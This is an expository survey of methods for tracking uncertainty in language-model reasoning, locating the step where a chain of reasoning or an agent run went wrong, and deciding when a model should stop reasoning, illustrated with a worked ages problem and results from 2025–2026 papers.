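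Exact calculation can require a great deal of computation. Thirty uncertain facts have more than a billion combinations of true and false, and although the rewriting in step 2 often avoids going through them all, no known method does so efficiently in every case. Scallop, another language that combines logic with neural networks, can reduce the work by keeping only the k most probable derivations. With k = 1, it would keep one of the two refund derivations and return 0.72 instead of 0.79. If the rest of the calculation is exact, any error this introduces makes a result like this one too low, because leaving out a derivation never adds support.

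If the photo and the courier's report both come from a dishonest courier, B1 and B2 aren't independent, and the method gives a wrong result unless someone adds the courier's honesty as a fact. The method also needs the right expression. A logic program lists its own derivations, but the expression for a language model's trace may be a guess.

### Graphs and patterns from traces

Researchers have tried to build the missing structure from the text of a trace. In *Theorem-of-Thought*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each problem in three styles: finding the best explanation, deducing from premises and generalising from examples. They turned each solution into a graph of steps. A second model then judged how each step related to the one before and gave the link a trust score θ of 0.95 if the later step followed logically from the earlier one, 0.60 if the relation was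 neutral and 0.10 if the steps contradicted each other.

The first step starts with a belief of 0.5. For a step with one parent, whose belief is p, the new belief is

pθ / (pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ)).

If a step has several parents, the method averages the results. It then chooses the graph with the highest average belief after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, and takes that graph's last step as the answer.

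This formula makes belief grow along a chain. Two links, each with a trust score of 0.95, raise it from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to 0.997, whereas multiplying the two scores gives 0.90. The formula is Bayes' rule for combining independent evidence about the same statement, but each step in a chain is a different statement that depends on the one before. As a result, ten neutral links in a row produce a belief of 0.98, even though none of the steps follows from the previous one. A contradiction followed by two good links also produces 0.98.

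The method can still help choose between solutions, because a graph with more good links gets a higher score. With Mistral-7B, it was the most accurate of four methods in four of six settings. On logic puzzles with three statements, it solved 70%, against 54% for the next best method. It came second on the hardest puzzles (43% against 46%) and on the hardest arithmetic problems (21% against 24%). The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the belief formula from the effect of choosing among three different solutions, and it doesn't test whether the beliefs are calibrated.

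Another approach is to keep the steps in order and examine how confidence rises and falls. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, describe these changes in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. One such statement is "confidence stays at or above 0.5 throughout". Its score is the margin by which it holds, so the chain 0.95, 0.3, 0.95, 0.95 scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the high values after the weak step don't raise the score. The statement "confidence reaches 0.9 at some point" scores 0.05 on the same chain.

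The method searches labelled examples for patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones, and a small network adjusts the thresholds for each question. The patterns typical of wrong answers were similar across different kinds of task, while those for right answers varied more. On the cause-and-effect questions, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE to 0.035, compared with 0.200 for average token probability. On mathematics, the same model's ECE was 0.109, and two other methods did better. In a test of how many patterns to use, the best setting had an ECE of 0.020 but an AUROC of only 0.617, so the confidence values were well calibrated but did not separate right from wrong answers very well.

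### Passing uncertainty between agents

An agent may be very confident in a conclusion that rests on a bad result from another agent. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) notes that methods designed for a single agent's sequence of steps don't transfer directly to networks in which an agent receives results from several others. The refund problem can also occur in such networks, since two agents that agree may both have relied on the same third agent.

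*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes several alternatives to simply multiplying the steps' confidence values. One, SAUP, gives more weight to uncertainty at steps that matter more in the current situation. Donaldson and colleagues use a belief network to estimate which stage of an agent's work is faulty. Tran-Truong and Le allow for recovery from errors by modeling the agent as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities.

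Suppose that at each step, an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing the task and a 5% chance of going off track. An agent that is off track has a 20% chance of getting back on track and a 10% chance of failing for good. Otherwise, the state stays the same. The chances of eventual success, s from on track and u from off track, satisfy

s = 0.10 + 0.85s + 0.05u

u = 0.20s + 0.70u,

which gives s = 0.86 and u = 0.57. Unlike a product, s doesn't fall just because another step has passed. But someone has to define the states and estimate the probabilities, and the model assumes that only the current state matters, not how the agent got there.

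All these methods estimate risk but don't give the next agent any alternative answers. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on weighted candidate answers, along with information about each from the model's hidden states. In the ages problem, an agent might pass on 99 with a weight of 0.70, 110 with 0.25 and "something else" with 0.05. When new evidence arrives, a trained network assigns each candidate an adjustment ρ, and the software multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(ρ), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If, given evidence that the total was 180, the network assigns 110 an adjustment of 2 and the others 0, the weights become 0.27, 0.71 and 0.02, and the answer changes from 99 to 110.

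Shi and colleagues tested this with two models on four sets of questions, giving some evidence to a first agent and more to a second. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight settings and used the fewest tokens. With Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, LProp's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best of four other methods and 0.59 for SAUP. However, LProp needs labelled training examples and access to hidden states, and its list of candidates stays fixed after the first agent creates it. If the right answer isn't on the list, new evidence can raise the weight of "something else" but can't add the answer.

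## Finding the step that went wrong

A low combined confidence value warns that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't locate the fault. Researchers use two definitions of where an inference failed. The first wrong step is the earliest one that is false or doesn't follow from what came before. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. The two differ in this solution to the ages problem:

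1. The two ages make up 18 shares.
2. One share is 8 years.
3. 18 × 8 is only 144, so one share is 9 years.
4. Allen is 99 now.
5. The answer is 99.

Step 2 is the first wrong step, but correcting it would change nothing because step 3 already corrects it. The decisive error is in step 5, which leaves out the ten years.

Correcting any one of several steps can repair the same solution. If a model misreads the total as 180 and concludes that one share is 10, correcting either the total or the share leads to the right answer, 109. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore targets the earliest step whose correction repairs the solution. The failure may become visible only much later, for instance in the final answer.

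### Comparing a solution with correct ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, look for errors by comparing a solution with correct solutions to the same question. Their method needs only the text a model writes, so it also works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. It has four stages:

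1. The model solves the question 20 times, with some randomness, and lists each step's operation, result and dependencies.
2. Software keeps the solutions that reach the known right answer.
3. It compares each step of the solution under examination with the steps of the correct ones.
4. A step gets a high score if many correct solutions contain something similar, and a low score if few do.

The simpler version measures how close two steps are in meaning and averages this over the correct solutions. The other version, GIBS, treats each solution as a graph and finds the largest part it shares with each correct solution. A step's target score is the fraction of correct solutions for which this common part includes the step. Suppose 12 of the 20 solutions to the ages problem are correct. In a wrong solution, "the two ages make up 18 shares" might match all 12 and score 1, while "one share is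 10" matches none and scores 0. A small network then learns to predict these scores, so it can evaluate a solution to a new question without the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts. GPT-4o labelled the steps as right or wrong, and against these labels GIBS had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.81. On MoreHopQA, it ranked first errors about as well as errors in general, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79. People also identified the error in 50 wrong MoreHopQA solutions from each of two models. The step they chose had the lowest score in 30 of the 50 solutions from one model and 40 of the 50 from the other.

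The scores also helped models correct themselves. One MoreHopQA question asks for the palindrome closest to the year in which the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. The model started from 1977, when the magazine began, instead of 1886, when the university that publishes it was founded. Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't help, but it corrected the mistake once it was shown that its opening steps had low scores. Across the wrong answers on MoreHopQA, step scores improved the success rate of corrections by up to 13.5% compared with feedback on the answer alone.

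Part of this gain may come from other differences between the prompts. The prompt with step scores also included the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to give a different answer, while the prompt with answer feedback included neither. A control that flagged random steps would show how much the scores themselves contributed.

The main practical limit is that someone must know the right answers when building the consensus. Liu and colleagues tried two substitutes on MoreHopQA, with these AUROCs:

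| Solutions used for the consensus | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Those with the most common answer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The most common answer works well as a substitute for a known answer only if it is usually right. The solutions with the most common answer overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4, but by only about 28% for Llama. When most solutions contain the same mistake, a correct step looks like the deviation. Using known answers usually prevents this, but not when several solutions reach the right answer through the same faulty step. If none of the 20 solutions is right, which is likely on the hardest questions, there is no correct solution to compare the others with.

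The method probably also gives low scores to correct steps that few solutions use. For example, a model could calculate that Darrell is 63 and subtract this from 162 to get Allen's age, 99. If only two of the 12 correct solutions include Darrell's age, the step that calculates it scores 0.17 even though it is correct. Among the fifth of steps with the lowest GIBS scores, 15% to 22% were correct, but this figure counts all correct steps in that group, not just the unusual ones.

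### Rebuilding the state of the reasoning

A step can look normal and still contradict something the model established fifty steps earlier. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects such conflicts by turning a single trace into a tree. A language model first labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or rejecting a branch. An ordinary program then applies the operations in order. Each node holds a result, everything the model had established on the way to it, and a status such as open, closed or contradictory. The tree therefore resembles an annotated record without confidence values.

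Other programs use the rules of the task to test whether a new result follows from its node, whether a branch can still lead to a solution, and whether the final answer is right. In one logic puzzle trace, the model split the problem into two cases at step 66 and contradicted the assumption of the first case at step 90. ARBOR found the contradiction, but a step verifier missed it and flagged step 112, where the model correctly rejected the first case.

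Four researchers reviewed the steps that ARBOR and several simpler methods flagged. Precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the researchers confirmed, and recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction without support | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| | Token confidence | 11% | 11% |
| | Step verifier | 9% | 9% |
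| Searching on after a correct solution | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Redundant text | 11% | 13% |
| Abandoning a promising line | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | Words such as "alternatively" | 27% | 62% |

The large lead in finding unsupported deductions is due in large part to the choice of tasks. The tasks were logic puzzles, number games and planning problems, where a program can calculate whether a step is allowed. The step verifier had no such program and was trained on mathematics. The recall figures also exclude errors that every method missed.

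The tree separates errors that make the answer wrong from those that waste time. When a trace contained a result that its established facts didn't permit, the odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high as in other traces of the same length on the same task. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these results. Abandoning a promising branch barely changed the odds (1.07 times), but in the median case the model worked elsewhere for 21% of the trace before returning, if it returned at all. Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained a complete correct solution that the model then abandoned, so the step that went wrong in those traces may be the decision to continue.

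Li and colleagues developed ARBOR only on Qwen3 models and would have to retune the part that reads the steps before using it on other models. They also exclude open-ended reasoning, mathematical proofs and agent tasks, because no program can readily determine whether a branch is still promising in those cases.

### Turning steps into code

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, cover more kinds of task by checking mechanically what they can and leaving the rest to a language model. Their procedure is as follows:

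1. A language model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal.
2. In a separate call, it translates the trace into steps. Each step names its premises, which must be items from that list or earlier steps.
3. Software checks the order of the premises, repeats the calculations and tests any constraints written as formulas.
4. A language model judges whether the remaining deductions follow from their premises and whether the conclusion follows from the steps.
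5. If a check fails, the original model receives a report naming the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

The separate first stage guards against a translator that changes the question to fit the reasoning. If a trace of the ages problem uses a total of 180, a translator that has read the trace might record 180 as a given fact, and every later calculation would pass. A list made from the question alone contains 162, so the step that introduces 180 has no valid premise.

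With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in all roles, VeryTrace raised the number of correct answers on 30 competition problems from 25 to 27. It raised the success rate in planning a robot's path from 60% to 89%, while the best other method reached 70%. It also raised accuracy on questions about family relations in short stories from 36% to 70%, but a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions did equally well. Software could carry out 81% of the calculation checks on the competition problems but only 3% of those on the family relations questions, which probably explains the difference.

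These figures measure final answers after repair, so they don't show how often VeryTrace identified the faulty step. In a separate test on GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. That test doesn't show how often it found the faulty step either, because it evaluated the verdict on each solution as a whole.

### Benchmarks for solutions and for agents

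ProcessBench scores whether a model locates the first error in a solution. A model can fail by not locating the error in a faulty solution or by reporting one in a sound solution. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), several models checked whole GSM8K solutions in a single pass. Qwen2.5-32B cleared 98% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 46% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 81% of the first errors but cleared only 79% of the sound solutions. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRMBench, another mathematics benchmark, also requires models to identify every wrong step after the first.

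Most benchmarks for finding errors in agent runs test whether a method can identify the decisive step and the agent responsible. In *FALAT*, Rafi and Kim (2026) searched backwards along the dependencies between steps in Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Their best configurations found the decisive step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams and 29.1% of runs by hand-built ones.

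The labels in such benchmarks are uncertain. Strictly, finding a decisive step requires correcting it and running the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises methods that adopt this definition but only have a judge read the log, because a reader can't tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that experts also disagreed when they labelled the runs in TraceElephant, a benchmark of natural failures. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

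Who&When Pro avoids the problem by creating the failures. It replayed runs exactly up to a chosen step, inserted one error there and let the agents continue, which produced 12,326 labels. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a run by their words and character sequences. The program located 88.5% of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

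The natural runs were also harder because they averaged about 27 candidate steps, compared with six in Who&When Pro, and the program had 218 runs to learn from instead of 6,257. Duan and colleagues also tested three older open models as judges without special training, and the best located 62% of the inserted errors. Today's leading models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current judge could do.

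A language model used as a judge is likely to be too lenient. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that even the strongest models it tested tended to label too many steps as correct. Where to look for the first error also depends on the task. Many first errors occurred at step 1 on question-answering and research tasks, while they tended to come later on tasks from the benchmark τ²-Bench.

### Errors with high confidence

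Reviewing the lowest-confidence steps first works only if errors tend to have low confidence, and often they don't.

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a theorem prover in which a model with 135 million parameters chooses each operation, exact software carries it out, and the proof checker Lean tests the result. One version failed on 101 of 218 problems. In every failure, the first error was at the last step, and in 55 of the 101 failures the model had given its wrong choice a probability of 0.9 or more. A reviewer who checked only steps where the model's probability was below 0.9 would have missed more than half of these errors.

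The error came from outdated input. To prove certain inequalities, the system subtracts squares from an expression, and the last step must classify the remainder as zero, a perfect square or something else. In one example, the remainder is 28, but the model was given the expression from one step earlier, 2x² − 8x + 36, whose constant term is a perfect square. That input makes the confident wrong choice easy to understand. When Zhou and Li supplied the current remainder, the number of proved problems rose from 117 to 191. Putting more emphasis on the last step in training, without correcting the input, lowered the number from 117 to 110.

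All 101 errors occurred at the same point of one narrow system, so the figure of 55 is weak evidence of how often other models are confidently wrong. But the errors do show how a confidence value can fail. The model's probability reflected the input it had, so it could not show that the input was out of date. The provenance field could have shown this by listing the remainder from the wrong step.

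Other results suggest the problem is wider. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, wrong steps usually had higher average token probabilities than right ones in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs as low as 0.25 (chance is 0.5). GIBS did much better but still missed many errors. On MoreHopQA, after the researchers set aside the fifth of steps with the lowest GIBS scores, only 56% to 71% of the rest were correct.

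Skipping high-confidence entries is unsafe even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a record has 900 entries accurately marked 0.95 and 100 accurately marked 0.6. The first group contains 45 errors and the second 40, so someone who reviews only the doubtful entries misses more than half of the errors. It is sensible to start with the doubtful entries, since each is eight times as likely to be wrong. But a reviewer also needs to examine a random sample of the confident entries and run checks that don't depend on confidence, such as repeating the arithmetic.

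### Whether annotations help people

Most of these methods produce marks for a person to read, and the evidence that such marks improve people's judgement is mixed. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, summarise several user studies:

- Fernandes and colleagues found that people rated a system more highly when they could see its reasoning, but performed no better.
- Nguyen and colleagues highlighted the supporting facts in a model's reasoning. This helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones more persuasive.
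- Sun and colleagues found that the certainty of the wording changed how much people relied on a model.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights in computer code suggested by a model. Marking the tokens with low probability helped less than marking those a programmer would probably need to edit.

The study of code is the most useful for designing a record because it compared two meanings of uncertainty on the same task. Programmers want to know what to change, and token probability is a poor guide to that. The result for highlighted facts suggests that, in a provenance display, neat links to sources may make a wrong conclusion look better checked than it is.

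A reviewer may still need provenance to judge a step. When the four researchers reviewed ARBOR's claims that a model had abandoned a promising line of reasoning, Li and colleagues also showed them the path through the tree, because it was rarely clear from the text alone whether the line was still promising. Even with the path, the researchers confirmed only 32% of the claims.

Conklin and North's own contribution is a design proposal with a prototype. Their workspace links each exchange with a model to its reasoning, sources and human comments, and would let users correct an early assumption and continue from there on a separate branch. To direct attention in long records, they suggest ranking each step v by

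S(v) = U(v) × D(v),

where U is a measure of uncertainty and D is the weight of the conclusions that depend on the step. As a simple version, let U be 1 minus the confidence value and D the number of later entries that depend on the step. In the sample record for the ages problem, "one share is 9 years" then scores 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 and comes first. The final answer has the lowest confidence but scores 0, because nothing depends on it.

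The rule corrects one weakness of reviewing by confidence alone, which ignores that an early error can spoil everything after it. It doesn't help with confident errors. The mistakes in SCOPE would have ranked near the bottom because they had little uncertainty and almost no steps after them. Conklin and North present the formula as a hypothesis, and they want users to be able to inspect any step, however low its score. Their ongoing evaluation compares the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning. It will count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

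## Deciding when to stop reasoning

Engineers also use intermediate results to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, since long reasoning is slow and expensive. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) examined traces from five reasoning models and found that 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Engineers can't simply cut all of these tokens, because the model may have dropped that answer for a while before returning to it, and nobody can tell when an answer first appears whether it will be the final one.

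### The value of more reasoning

A model should stop when the expected gain from more reasoning is less than its cost. Let V be the value of a right answer, c the cost of one token, and p(t) the probability that the model's answer is right if it stops after t tokens. Another n tokens then have a net value of

V · (E[p(t + n)] − p(t)) − c · n,

where E[p(t + n)] is the expected value of the later probability, given the evidence available after t tokens. The model should stop if this net value is zero or less for every n.

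The rule comes from research on anytime algorithms, a term that Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988. An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer tends to improve with time. Around the same period, Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, developed ways for a program to treat its calculations as actions with benefits and drawbacks. Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the program's eventual action, minus the loss from the delay. Engineers often estimated the improvement from a performance profile, a curve measured in advance that shows the average quality of an algorithm's answers after a given running time.

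Let g be the probability that a reasoning model's answer is wrong now but would be right after n more tokens, and h the probability that it is right now but would be wrong by then. The expected improvement is g − h. If g is 0.10 and h is 0.02 for another 500 tokens, generating them raises the chance of a right answer by 0.08. They are therefore worth generating if a right answer is worth more than 500 / 0.08 = 6,250 tokens.

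A confidence value alone isn't enough to decide when to stop reasoning. A model with a 0.5 chance of being right should stop if more reasoning won't change that, while a model with a 0.9 chance should probably continue if a short check would catch most of the remaining errors. Knowing that the answer is likely to change isn't enough either, because it may change for the worse.

Researchers also use this trade-off to compare stopping methods. One formula in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* scores a method as its average accuracy minus λ times its average resource use. If resource use is measured in tokens, λ corresponds to c/V, the price of a token relative to the value of a right answer. Companies with different values of λ can reasonably prefer different methods.

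### Interrupting the ages problem

Nobody knows p(t) while a model is working, so stopping rules rely on signals, many of which come from provisional answers. When Dong and colleagues interrupted a trace, they had the model pick the most probable token each time and cut its reply at the first line break, or after 48 tokens at most. On the ages problem, each reply took four or five tokens. These were Qwen3-32B's answers:

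| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, and the early 99 is only Allen's present age. Simple stopping rules would have had very different outcomes:

| Rule | Answer | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after two equal answers in a row | 99 | about 137 |
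| Stop after three equal answers in a row | 109 | about 1,056 |
| Always stop after 256 tokens | 112 | about 261 |
| Always stop after 512 tokens | 109 | 517 |
| Let the model finish | 109 | 1,065 |

Stopping after two equal answers uses few tokens but gives the wrong answer. Waiting for three gives the right one but saves less than 1% of the tokens, partly because the interruptions were far apart by then. If the model had also answered 109 after 640 tokens, interrupting it every 128 tokens would have ended the reasoning at 768. The best rule in the table is a fixed limit of 512 tokens, but an engineer would have to know in advance that this problem needs about that many.

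The example also shows the danger of looking only a short way ahead. The first 128 tokens brought no improvement, and the next 256 only replaced one wrong answer with others. A rule that stopped when the next stretch of reasoning seemed unlikely to help would have stopped at the beginning.

### Signals for stopping

Published methods mainly use four kinds of signal, including confidence and agreement. Confidence rules stop when the model gives its provisional answer a high enough probability. DEER, a common baseline, prompts the model for an answer when it writes a word such as "Wait" and stops if the answer's average token probability exceeds 0.95. Agreement rules, such as Answer Convergence and Dynasor, stop when enough successive answers match.

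Entropy rules measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The EAT method inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, measures the entropy just after it, and stops when the entropy has settled. EAT doesn't need a full provisional answer. It can stop while the model is still very unsure, if the uncertainty is no longer changing.

Other rules use a probe trained to detect from the hidden states whether the model is ready to answer, which avoids repeatedly interrupting the model.

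Most of these signals work best when answers are short. In a programming task, the first 20 tokens of a provisional answer may contain only standard opening lines, so a high probability for them is weak evidence that the program works. Comparing successive answers also takes a lot of computation, since each one is a complete program.

### Wrong exits and lost answers

Min and colleagues tested confidence and agreement as stopping rules on full traces from five models and five benchmarks. They checked the provisional answer at the first point where each rule would have stopped. That answer was wrong in 44% of cases with a confidence threshold of 0.95 and in 64% with a rule requiring three equal answers in a row. On the AIME mathematics competitions, the answer at the agreement rule's first stopping point was wrong for up to 83% of the problems.

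These error rates overstate the harm the rules would do, because full reasoning may also end with a wrong answer. If a model would have given a wrong answer after 20,000 tokens anyway, stopping it at 2,000 saves tokens without reducing accuracy. Min and colleagues therefore checked how the traces ended. Full reasoning would have corrected 42% of the confidence rule's wrong answers and 55% of the agreement rule's. Multiplying these shares by the error rates of 44% and 64% suggests that roughly 19% of the confidence exits and 35% of the agreement exits would have given a wrong answer where full reasoning would have given a right one. Both rates are still far too high for most uses.

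Dong and colleagues measure this harm directly. For a question q, let F(q) be 1 if full reasoning gives the right answer and C(q) be 1 if the stopping rule does. The rule loses the question when F(q) = 1 and C(q) = 0. The lost-correct risk is the share of all questions that it loses:

R = Pr(F = 1 and C = 0).

Suppose full reasoning answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a stopping rule answers 780 correctly, including 20 that full reasoning gets wrong. The rule misses 40 questions that full reasoning gets right, so its lost-correct risk is 4%, although accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points. The fall in accuracy can never be larger than the risk, because it equals the risk minus the share of questions that only the stopping rule gets right.

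The measure treats all wrong answers as equally bad and ignores the quality of the reasoning behind right ones. It also does not penalize a rule for stopping immediately on a question that full reasoning would get wrong. When training a rule, it is therefore more useful to label each example by whether stopping there would give a wrong answer where full reasoning would give a right one than by whether the provisional answer is right.

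### Certifying a rule on calibration data

An engineer can estimate the risk on a set of calibration questions with known answers, but a rule may do well on a small set by luck. Dong and colleagues allow for this with a statistical method called Learn-then-Test. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a limit α for the risk, such as 5%, and a probability δ of wrongly approving an unsafe rule, also 5%.
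2. Arrange the candidate rules from cautious to aggressive, for example from long token limits to short ones.
3. Count the questions k that a candidate loses among the n calibration questions.
4. Calculate the probability of losing k or fewer if the true risk were α. Approve the candidate if this probability is at most δ.
5. Continue to the next candidate, and end the testing at the first failure.
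6. Use the approved candidate with the lowest cost, or full reasoning if no approved candidate is cheaper.

With 59 calibration questions, a rule passes only if it loses none, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 200 questions, it may lose up to four. A rule must therefore lose clearly fewer than 5% of the calibration questions to qualify for a 5% guarantee. Stopping at the first failure matters because an engineer who tested a hundred thresholds independently would probably approve some unsafe ones by chance. When the procedure compares two families of rules, it divides δ between them.

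The guarantee depends on later questions coming from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The researchers tested what happens when they don't by applying approved rules to a different benchmark with the same model. The risk exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 transfers for learned rules and in the same number for fixed token limits. The highest risk was 45.0% for learned rules and 50.8% for fixed token limits.

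Most failures occurred when a rule moved from a task with short traces to one with long traces. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed limit calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions in MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, and a learned rule lost 21.6%. Moving a rule in the other direction was mostly safe, but it let the model reason for longer than necessary. Repeating the certification on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 cases.

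A company can't tell from the answers it delivers whether a stopping rule cut the model off before it could correct a mistake, because it never sees the answers the model would have reached by continuing. To find these failures, it has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers. This is a good reason to keep some full traces even after a stopping rule has passed its test.

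### Learned rules and fixed limits

Many papers compare a stopping rule only with full reasoning, although a fixed token limit is much simpler and saves tokens too. Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed token limit in 15 combinations of model and benchmark, holding both methods to the same 5% risk limit. The learned rule interrupts the model at up to 14 points and combines eight features, including confidence, entropy, agreement among the answers so far, and the frequency of words such as "wait". It saved 22.7% of the tokens on average, and the fixed limit saved 20.5%.

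The small average difference hides large ones:

| Task and model | Fixed limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |

On GPQA-Diamond, some right answers appear only after many thousands of tokens, so a single token limit that is safe for every question has to be very long. A learned rule can stop earlier on the other questions. On MMLU-Pro, full reasoning fails on 18% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model. A fixed limit cuts every long trace on those questions without adding risk, while the learned rule often lets them continue because it detects no sign that an answer is ready.

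The researchers certified four single-signal rules together, based on confidence, entropy, sudden rises in confidence, and agreement. These rules saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes strong for a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet a 5% limit, so it rarely stops reasoning early. The researchers tested simplified versions of the published signals under one protocol, so the result doesn't rank the original methods, but it shows that a saving over full reasoning is weak evidence for a clever rule.

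In this experiment, a simple linear probe on the hidden states of one layer of Qwen3-8B saved 14.1% on MATH-500 and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, less than the learned rule on both. A stronger probe might do better.

The cost of interruptions can also reverse the ranking. If the computer keeps the model's earlier calculations in memory, a provisional answer requires generating only its own tokens, which averaged between 4.3 and 11.0. Customers of an online service may have to resend and pay for the whole trace at every interruption, and again when reasoning resumes. When resent text cost a quarter as much as new text, the fixed limit did better in all 15 combinations than the learned rule with 14 interruptions.

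A fixed limit also shortens the slowest replies more than a learned rule does. On MMLU-Pro, nine out of ten replies from Qwen3-8B arrived within 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 seconds with the learned rule and 48 seconds with the fixed limit. A certified fixed limit is a modern use of the old performance profile. An engineer can start with one and add a learned rule only if it shortens reasoning more on the same calibration questions.

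### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Confidence and agreement have high error rates as signals for stopping, so Min and colleagues developed PUMA, a method that first checks whether the reasoning is still making progress. A small language model compares each new step with the one before and flags steps that add nothing new. PUMA requests a provisional answer only when a step is flagged. It stops if two answers at flagged steps agree, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and confidence hasn't dropped by more than 0.03. If a long trace keeps repeating itself without passing this test, a fallback rule can stop it with a confidence of only 0.8.

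PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average across five models and five benchmarks. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. All of that gain came from two AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the larger benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the model's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 55.6%. The results support the claim that PUMA saves many tokens with little loss of accuracy, but not that it improves accuracy in general.

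Removing the check for repetition raised the same model's token savings from 35.6% to 46.0%, but lowered its accuracy to 56.1%. The fallback rule mostly saved tokens on problems that the model would have got wrong anyway. In three models, 53% to 68% of the traces it stopped ended with a wrong answer both with and without PUMA.

### Predicting the arrival of the final answer

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect when a model has reached the answer it will eventually give. They collected complete reasoning traces and used another language model to find the first place where each trace arrived at its final answer. The classifier learned from the reasoning model's hidden states to label tokens before that point 0 and tokens after it 1. In use, it stops the reasoning when most of its last ten predictions are 1.

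The label depends on the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong, so TERMINATOR predicts the answer full reasoning would produce, not whether that answer would be correct. A perfect version would keep every correct answer that full reasoning produces. It would not recover a correct answer that the model reaches and later abandons, and on a question the model cannot answer correctly, it would wait until the final wrong answer appeared.

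On four benchmarks, TERMINATOR shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the average response time on a set of MATH-500 problems from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. When Nagle and colleagues trained it on one kind of task and tested it on another, it usually stopped later. A version trained only on programming kept 96% of the reasoning on GPQA.

### Giving up on a hopeless question

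A rule that waits for high confidence can't stop a model that never becomes confident, and the resulting traces are long. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that Qwen3-4B used about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems it solved and more than 25,000 on those it didn't. Under a value-of-computation criterion, a low chance of success justifies continuing only if more reasoning is likely to raise it.

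Their method, CoDE-Stop, requests a provisional answer at each "Wait" and records its confidence c. It stops if the confidence reaches a threshold, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first steps. It also stops if there have been too many signs of trouble. A step i counts as a bad sign if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55.

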